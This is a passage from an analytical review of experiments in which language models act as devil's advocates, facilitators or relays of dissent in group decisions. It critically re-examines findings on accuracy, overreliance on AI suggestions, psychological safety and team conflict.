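Each group saw a random selection of cases, and some cases were harder than others. To keep groups with easy cases from looking better than they were, Chiang and colleagues scored each decision against how other groups did on the same case:

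standardised score = (group's result − average result on that case) ÷ standard deviation of results on that case

The result is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. If 60% of groups got a case right, the standard deviation is 0.49, so a correct decision scores +0.82 and a wrong one −1.22. If 90% got it right, a correct decision scores +0.33 and a wrong one −3. A group's standardised accuracy is its average score over the eight cases. The researchers scored reliance the same way, separately for right and wrong suggestions.

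Groups with the interactive devil's advocate against the AI scored 0.135 higher on accuracy than groups without an advocate (95% interval 0.002 to 0.269, p = 0.047). On a case that 60% of groups get right, this is a gain of about 7 percentage points, or roughly half an extra correct decision in every eight, with an interval from almost zero to about 13 points.

No version significantly reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, and neither version that opposed the majority had a significant effect on accuracy or reliance.

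The break-even rule can't be applied to standardised scores, because they show how groups compare but not how many wrong suggestions the groups followed. This matters because a gain in accuracy with an AI that is right only 56% of the time might disappear or reverse with a more accurate AI.

### How much one borderline result can bear

Chiang and colleagues compared four kinds of advocate with no advocate on three outcomes, for a total of twelve comparisons. If no advocate had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 46%. The comparisons are not independent, because they share a control group and accuracy depends on reliance, so the true chance is probably lower, though still well above 5%. A standard correction for the four accuracy comparisons alone would raise the p-value from 0.047 to 0.19. Chiang and colleagues mention no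 such correction in their 2024 paper.

The other results don't make the gain in accuracy more convincing. Better accuracy has to come from following more right suggestions or fewer wrong ones, and neither rate changed significantly with this advocate. The gain also appeared mainly on the kinds of defendant the AI had been trained on (0.122, p = 0.069), and not reliably on those its training hadn't prepared it for. Chiang and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5 had no information about the gap in the training data. It could raise the possibility of bias but couldn't identify which suggestions were affected.

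Surprisingly, groups that saw opening questions against the AI followed slightly more of its right suggestions than groups without an advocate (0.200, p = 0.062). Members may have found the objections weak and felt reassured, as readers of GPT-4o's weak objection to the answer about water might have, but the difference could just as easily be chance.

The experiment also doesn't show that the interactive advocate against the AI was better than the other three. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between interactive advocates and opening questions, and the difference between opposing the AI and opposing the majority was just short of significant (p = 0.064). Chiang and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 wasn't persuasive enough to change a majority's mind, or that challenging the majority made members less confident and less willing to talk. But the advocate against the AI also had to change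 the majority's mind whenever most members agreed with the AI. If the difference is real, it may come from cases where most members disagreed with the AI, because the advocate against the majority was then arguing for the AI's suggestion.

The experiment was too small to settle much. Groups without an advocate saw about 84 wrong suggestions, and groups with an interactive advocate that argued against the AI saw about 98. By the earlier estimate, detecting a fall in overreliance from 40% to 30% takes about 360 decisions on wrong suggestions in each condition. If the true gain in accuracy were half the estimated one, an experiment would need about 200 groups per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The result is a good reason to repeat the experiment with more groups, but not to add an advocate to a real committee.

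### Longer discussions and lower ratings

The evidence about the groups' experience is firmer. With the interactive advocate against the AI, members wrote about 198 more words than in groups without an advocate (95% interval 90 to 307). They also thought less of each other's contributions:

| Rating of teammates' information (1 to 5) | No advocate | Interactive advocate against the AI | p |
|---|---|---|---|
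| Precision | 4.39 | 3.94 | 0.010 |
| Usefulness | 4.41 | 3.82 | < 0.001 |

These members rated their own performance the lowest of the five conditions, at 4.11 out of 5, although their measured accuracy was the highest. The only significant difference in self-rated performance was between them and groups that saw opening questions against the AI (4.42). Their ratings didn't differ significantly from those of groups without an advocate. Ratings of mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration didn't differ significantly between conditions, so the longer discussions don't seem to have felt like much more work.

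Chiang and colleagues think that constant argument caused some discomfort or discord. Another, more direct explanation is that the interactive advocate picked out members who agreed with the AI and criticised their reasoning in front of the others, which could make anyone's contribution look imprecise. Some of those contributions may have deserved the criticism, and the ratings don't show whether the group became unfairly critical or began to notice bad arguments.

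Participants felt more as if they were collaborating with the interactive advocates than with those that only asked opening questions, and they rated the interactive advocates' quality higher. In the chats, members often answered the objections, and some called them interesting. But the GPT-3.5 advocates also repeated themselves, replied after the conversation had moved on, and asked for facts that nobody had. Some groups mocked the advocate or stopped listening, and one member wrote, "Let the devil dance by its own." A newer model would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but members could still ignore it.

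*The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration* (Yan, Han and colleagues, 2025) put supportive or contrarian AI teammates into three-person chats without telling the participants. The 905 participants worked on a creative task, an ethical dilemma, or a survival exercise with an expert answer, and were poor at spotting which teammates were AIs. Outside raters scored the quality of discussion lower with contrarian teammates and higher with supportive ones. Hiding the fact that a machine has been told to object is therefore not enough to make its dissent productive, though a discussion that raters dislike can still end in a good decision.

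### When members hold different information

In the reoffending experiments, every member saw the same eight facts, so an objection could make them reconsider those facts but couldn't bring out new ones. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, used a hiring task in which members had to pool what they knew. Groups of three chose among candidates A, B and C for a university post. Members knew that the right choice was the candidate with the most "exceptional" ratings. Each candidate had ten ratings, of which everyone saw the same four and each member saw two more that the others didn't.

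| Exceptional ratings visible to | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Member 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Member 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| The group, if everyone shares | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Each member therefore started with a different favourite.

A third of the 138 groups had no AI help. In the rest, the language model GPT-5 read the chat and could send a summary, a nudge to a quiet member, or a devil's advocate message. It played devil's advocate when members agreed quickly without objections, naming their favourite candidate and arguing for another. In some groups it wrote to everyone, and in others to each member privately. It had only the candidate ratings that members mentioned, and it wasn't told which candidate was right.

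All three members chose the right candidate in 32.6% of groups without help and in 56.5% of groups with either kind of help (p = 0.022 for each). Because the measure requires a unanimous vote, groups could do better on it by choosing better or just by agreeing more often. The odds ratios that Córdova and colleagues report for unanimity make it possible to work out the numbers:

| Final vote | No help | Private messages | Messages to everyone |
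|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous and right | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| Unanimous and wrong | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Split | 23 | 9 | 8 |

The share of unanimous groups that chose the right candidate was similar without help (65%), with private messages (70%) and with messages to everyone (68%), but far fewer groups stayed split when they had help. Most of the additional unanimous votes were for the right candidate, so the help was valuable. However, some of the split groups probably had two votes for A, so the benefit might have been smaller if a majority had been enough, as it was in the 2024 reoffending experiment.

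The summaries are a more likely cause of the groups' agreement than the devil's advocate messages, which were meant to challenge it. Nearly every participant received summaries, and the example in GPT-5's instructions listed how many exceptional ratings each candidate had so far, the count that determined the right answer. The devil's advocate messages reached 56% of participants when they were private and 76% when they were shared, yet both kinds of group succeeded equally often. Every group that got summaries could also get devil's advocate messages, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It also can't measure overreliance, since the AI never suggested a candidate.

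For comparison, *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI that helped groups share information rather than playing devil's advocate. In the experiment, 281 groups of five had to choose the best of three cities for a sports event, using 30 facts spread among the members. In some groups, GPT-4o encouraged everyone to contribute and kept track of the pros and cons. These groups mentioned about three more facts than groups without help, but 23% of them chose the best city, compared with 31% of the others (not a significant difference). Missing facts weren't the only obstacle, because 63% of the groups with GPT-4o would have chosen the best city if they had counted the good and bad points they mentioned.

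This help may have failed for reasons other than the lack of a devil's advocate. Córdova's groups were smaller than Alsobay's, used a newer model and knew the rule for the right answer. They also began with three different favourites, whereas the facts given to each of Alsobay's participants made the same wrong city look best. Research on human dissent suggests that groups gain most from an objection when they start out agreeing on a wrong answer, so Alsobay's task would be a harder and more informative test of an AI devil's advocate.

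None of these experiments combined an AI's suggestion with information that only some members had, though many real teams have both. A nurse may know something about a patient that isn't in the record an AI used for its diagnosis. An AI devil's advocate that asks the team for reasons to doubt the diagnosis gives the nurse an opportunity to mention it. A junior member might not speak up in front of a senior doctor, however. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) examines AI counter-arguments in groups with such differences in power.

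## Conflict, psychological safety and satisfaction in teams

Conflict, psychological safety, satisfaction and workload can each change without the others, so measuring one in an experiment doesn't show how the others changed. For example, if a nurse doubts a diagnosis but doesn't feel safe telling the doctor, the meeting may pass without conflict and still leave the nurse dissatisfied.

Reducing conflict can make a team more likely to miss an AI's errors. Suppose an AI gives a team ten suggestions, two of them wrong, and the team argues about four, including both wrong ones. A remedy that prevented all four arguments would remove two pointless disputes and two that might have caught an error. Scores on a conflict questionnaire would improve without reflecting the lost chances to catch those errors.

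### Conflict itself

A limited search found no experiment that directly measured task or relationship conflict in teams while an AI gave reasons for a suggestion or argued against one. Researchers could measure such conflict directly by asking members of teams that use AI questions like Jehn's.

In *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming*, a review of research on teams of people and AI agents, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that AI teammates impose less social and emotional burden than human ones and may be more compliant in a conflict. They add that an AI's lack of emotional involvement could reduce emotional support within the team and affect its cohesion. If they are right, an AI that raises objections might cause fewer quarrels than a person would, but it might not bring members closer together. The review does not measure these effects, and it presents conflict in such teams as a subject for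 future research.

Some experiments come close to measuring conflict. Chiang and colleagues' interactive devil's advocate lowered members' ratings of each other's information even though accuracy was higher. However, a low rating may reflect a weak argument as easily as resentment. Participants in other experiments answered questions about psychological safety, satisfaction and workload.

### Three seniors and one junior

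The most detailed of these is *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, by Soohwan Lee and colleagues (2026). They put 96 Korean adults into 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". Each group held two 20-minute discussions by text chat, one about whom to promote to team leader and one about which contractor to hire.

The researchers assigned the roles at random and gave juniors two reasons to keep quiet. First, seniors could award the junior a bonus after the discussions, although everyone got the same pay in the end. Second, the researchers steered the two roles towards different answers by telling seniors to protect the company's stability and juniors to prove themselves with a bold choice, so the junior usually started out disagreeing with all three seniors.

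Every group held one discussion without an AI, which served as the baseline. In the other discussion, 12 groups had an AI that argued against the majority. About every eight messages, the language model GPT-4o summarised what most members seemed to think, then posted a message that first agreed with them and then raised a gentle objection or question. Everyone knew these messages came from an AI.

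The other 12 groups had the same AI, but the junior could also send it private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own opinion. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) explain the reasoning behind this design in *Amplifying Minority Voices*, but they didn't test it. A member who is afraid to disagree could get an objection into the discussion without confronting anyone. An ordinary anonymous channel would still reveal that somebody in the group disagreed, and in a group of four the others might guess who. Here, seniors didn't know the private channel existed, and because the AI also posted its own objections, they couldn't tell which ones came from the junior.

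The table shows how juniors' ratings changed from the baseline, as estimated by a statistical model that accounts for each person's ratings in both discussions. Ratings are on scales from 1 to 7, and an asterisk marks a change with p < 0.05.

| Juniors' rating | Counter-arguments | Counter-arguments and relayed messages |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the outcome | +1.17* | −0.63* |
| Psychological safety | −0.01 | −1.40* |
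| Feeling marginalised | −0.53* | +0.96* |
| Influence on the outcome | +0.43 | −1.24* |
| Support from teammates | +0.01 | −1.04* |
| Mental demand | −0.24 | +0.81* |
| Time pressure | +0.40 | +1.08* |
| Frustration | −0.57 | +0.40 |

With counter-arguments alone, juniors were more satisfied and felt less marginalised, but they felt no safer expressing their opinions. None of the workload ratings rose significantly, so there is no sign that the counter-arguments burdened the juniors.

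Juniors felt less safe, more marginalised and less influential when messages were relayed, the opposite of what the researchers had hoped for. Both versions included the AI's own objections, so the private channel most likely caused the difference. The seniors' ratings changed much less in either version.

The evidence is weak for Lee and colleagues' claim that relaying messages increased juniors' participation. Juniors typed about 130 more characters than at baseline, but the difference was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and they didn't send more messages. Some of the extra text may have been private notes to the AI.

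### Why the private channel backfired

In interviews, seniors admitted to disregarding the AI. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one said. Another said its words carried less weight because it wasn't a person. Seniors also noticed that the AI objected to whatever the majority currently thought, so its position changed when theirs did. Some found this artificial.

Being ignored affected the junior personally when the AI's message was a reworded version of the junior's own opinion, but not when the AI had raised its own objection. The junior watched three seniors dismiss the opinion and couldn't defend it without revealing whose it was. One junior had expected their opinion to get more recognition through the AI and felt intimidated when it didn't.

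Nemeth's finding that people discount assigned dissent suggests another reason. The junior's disagreement was sincere, at least within the role, but relaying it to protect the junior's identity made it look assigned, which may have made it less persuasive.

The channel was also awkward to use. Juniors had to follow the discussion, decide what to say openly and what to send to the AI, and then wait for its next turn. By then, the conversation might have moved on. One junior complained that the AI made their idea sound too formal. Another wondered who would be responsible if the AI's words changed the decision.

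Lee and colleagues suggest letting juniors edit the reworded message and choose when it appears. They also suggest asking every member to reply briefly to an objection before the group votes. Requiring replies would make an objection harder to ignore, whoever wrote it, like the devil's advocacy procedure in the strategy experiments. The researchers tested neither idea.

### How far the results reach

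The experiment had 96 participants, but only 12 juniors in each AI condition. It estimated no change in juniors' psychological safety with counter-arguments, but the 95% interval runs from about −0.56 to +0.54, so the AI could have made them feel about half a point safer or less safe. The experiment measured psychological safety with a single question about how comfortable people felt expressing their opinions in the group.

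The full results compare juniors' ratings with the baseline 28 times, 14 for each AI condition. After a strict correction for that many comparisons, the rise in satisfaction from counter-arguments would remain significant, as would the effects of relayed messages on psychological safety, marginalisation and influence. The fall in marginalisation with counter-arguments and the rise in mental demand with relayed messages would no longer be significant. Juniors in the two AI conditions gave the same average rating for mental demand, 4.67. The estimated changes from baseline differ because the juniors with relayed messages had found their baseline discussion less demanding.

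Neither business decision had a correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether any group decided better. Juniors who heard the AI argue against the majority were more satisfied, even though groups chose what the seniors preferred about 80% of the time. They may have felt that the group had given their side a fair hearing. But an organisation could use such an AI to make junior staff feel heard while changing nothing, and a satisfaction survey wouldn't distinguish that from a fair hearing.

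The AI also opposed the majority's opinion rather than another AI's suggestion. The junior had always been steered away from the majority's opinion, so the AI's objections supported the junior. One senior said the junior seemed more willing to speak because at least somebody agreed with them. In a team checking an AI's suggestion, the junior might be the only member who accepts it, and a devil's advocate would then give the seniors more arguments against the junior. This experiment provides no evidence that the junior would enjoy that.

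### The same groups in an earlier paper

*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports what looks like a separate experiment, with 48 people in 12 groups of three seniors and one junior. AI counter-arguments increased satisfaction among both juniors and seniors but did not significantly change psychological safety or workload. This might seem to confirm the 2026 result.

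The two papers almost certainly describe the same 12 groups. In both, the average psychological safety rating with counter-arguments is 4.08 for juniors and 6.17 for seniors, with identical standard deviations. The 2025 scores for satisfaction, workload and opinion of the AI also match the averages of the corresponding ratings in the 2026 paper, apart from rounding. Treating the 2025 paper as a replication would therefore count the same 12 juniors twice.

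The overlap does make it possible to work out something that neither paper reports. At baseline, the average psychological safety rating was 4.25 for all 24 juniors and 3.67 for the 12 who later appear in the counter-argument results. The other 12, who had relayed messages, must have averaged 4.83:

(24 × 4.25 − 12 × 3.67) ÷ 12 = 4.83

With relayed messages, their average fell by 1.66 points to 3.17. But the two sets of juniors already differed by 1.16 points in discussions without AI, and with so few people chance could easily produce such a gap. Unusually high ratings tend to be lower the next time people are asked, so the relay may not have caused all of the fall. Chance is unlikely to explain all of it either, because 3.17 is more than a point below the baseline average for all 24 juniors.

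The workload score in the 2025 paper matches the 2026 figures only if it includes people's ratings of their own success, with a higher rating counted as more workload. A group that felt it had done well would therefore appear to have worked harder. The score's small rise, from 3.93 to 4.12, wasn't significant and may partly reflect satisfaction.

### Too little challenge or too much

In their 2025 paper, Lee and colleagues propose a trade-off between critical thinking and group satisfaction. In their account, a moderate amount of challenge from the AI improves the group's decisions, which makes members more satisfied and more willing to keep using the AI. Continued use then encourages more critical thinking. Too much challenge overloads members and strains relations between them. They become less satisfied and stop wanting to use the AI, and their decisions get worse.

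They say plainly that they haven't tested this model. Their experiment used a single rate of objections, so it couldn't show where moderate ends and excessive begins, and it didn't measure the quality of decisions. One senior's experience does fit the idea of diminishing returns: the AI's objections were a useful trigger at first, but the senior increasingly ignored them. A junior thought that if the outcome would be the same anyway, the group might as well decide without the AI and save the energy. (The 2026 paper quotes an almost identical remark as a complaint about relayed messages, but in the 2025 paper it comes from someone who had only the counter-arguments.)

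The weakest step in the model is the claim that better decisions lead to greater satisfaction. In the 1986 strategy experiment, devil's advocacy produced better recommendations than consensus but left members less satisfied. People often can't tell how good their decision was, so their satisfaction may depend more on how the discussion felt. If so, a team could stop using an AI that was improving its decisions, or keep using one that was pleasant but didn't improve them.

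Yan and colleagues provide some evidence that a more insistent AI can reduce psychological safety. In their experiment, contrarian AI teammates lowered it, while supportive ones didn't affect it. They measured psychological safety with seven questions, including whether it was safe to take a risk on the team and whether members held mistakes against each other, so their measure is broader than Lee's single question about feeling comfortable expressing opinions.

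The two experiments differed in several ways that could explain why only one found a fall in psychological safety:

| | Lee's counter-arguments | Yan's contrarian teammates |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Labelled as an AI | Presented as an ordinary teammate |
| Place in the group | Added to four people | Took the place of one or two of three people |
| Style | Agreed first, then asked or objected gently | Challenged and questioned throughout |
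| Approximate frequency | 7 messages in 20 minutes | 12 messages per AI in 10 minutes |

The frequencies are estimates based on how the researchers programmed each AI and, in Lee's case, how much people wrote. Each of Yan's contrarians spoke more than three times as often per minute as Lee's AI, which fits the idea that too much challenge does harm. But people may also have felt less safe because they thought a fellow human kept disagreeing with them. If so, it would be better to label AI objectors openly, although the label also led Lee's seniors to ignore the AI.

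Yan's analysis doesn't settle this. The effect remained after the researchers allowed for how well each participant could tell AI teammates from people, but participants were generally poor at this, so the result is weak evidence about an AI that everyone can identify. The emotional and social tone of the AI's language explained part of its effect on discussion quality but little of its effect on psychological safety, so softening the wording might not be enough. An experiment could separate the effect of the AI label from the effect of how often objections are raised by giving groups the same objections at the same rate and varying only whether they appeared to come from a person or an AI.

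### Rationales and team relations

A rationale could affect relations between team members quite differently from a counter-argument. It might give them something to examine together, so that they argue about the AI's reasons instead of each other's competence. It could also strengthen the position of whoever already agrees with the AI. If two members want to follow a suggestion and one doesn't, a fluent rationale leaves the doubter with a written argument to answer as well as two colleagues.

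In the second case, the team might well report less conflict, because the doubter gives up sooner. If the rationale persuaded every member, as rationales often persuade individuals, the team would have little to argue about whether the suggestion was right or wrong, so it would be more harmonious but also more prone to overreliance.

*Better Together?* (2024) describes both kinds of discussion among people with no expertise in AI. Groups considered explanations of an AI system and discussed whether an organisation should deploy it. In one group, a member believed that the system misrepresented reality, while another thought it could make decisions more objective. They discussed the disagreement but did not resolve it in the time they had, and the majority voted against deployment. The paper describes this as a case of explanations and discussion supporting each other.

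Another group put agreement ahead of scrutiny. One member changed their decision to keep the group in harmony, and a second followed. A third member said, without evidence, that AI was inevitable, which pushed the group into a quick decision despite remaining disagreement. The explanations didn't prevent this. On a measure of open conflict, this group would probably have looked healthier than the one that argued.

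These descriptions of particular conversations can't show that explanations caused either the open disagreement or the conformity. The groups were also deciding whether to adopt an AI, not whether to follow one of its suggestions. To show that rationales ease conflict, researchers would need to give teams the same right and wrong suggestions, with or without a rationale, and ask members about task and relationship conflict after each decision. Fewer arguments over right suggestions would save the team trouble, but if arguments over wrong suggestions disappeared as well, the rationale would have reduced conflict while leaving the team less able to catch errors.
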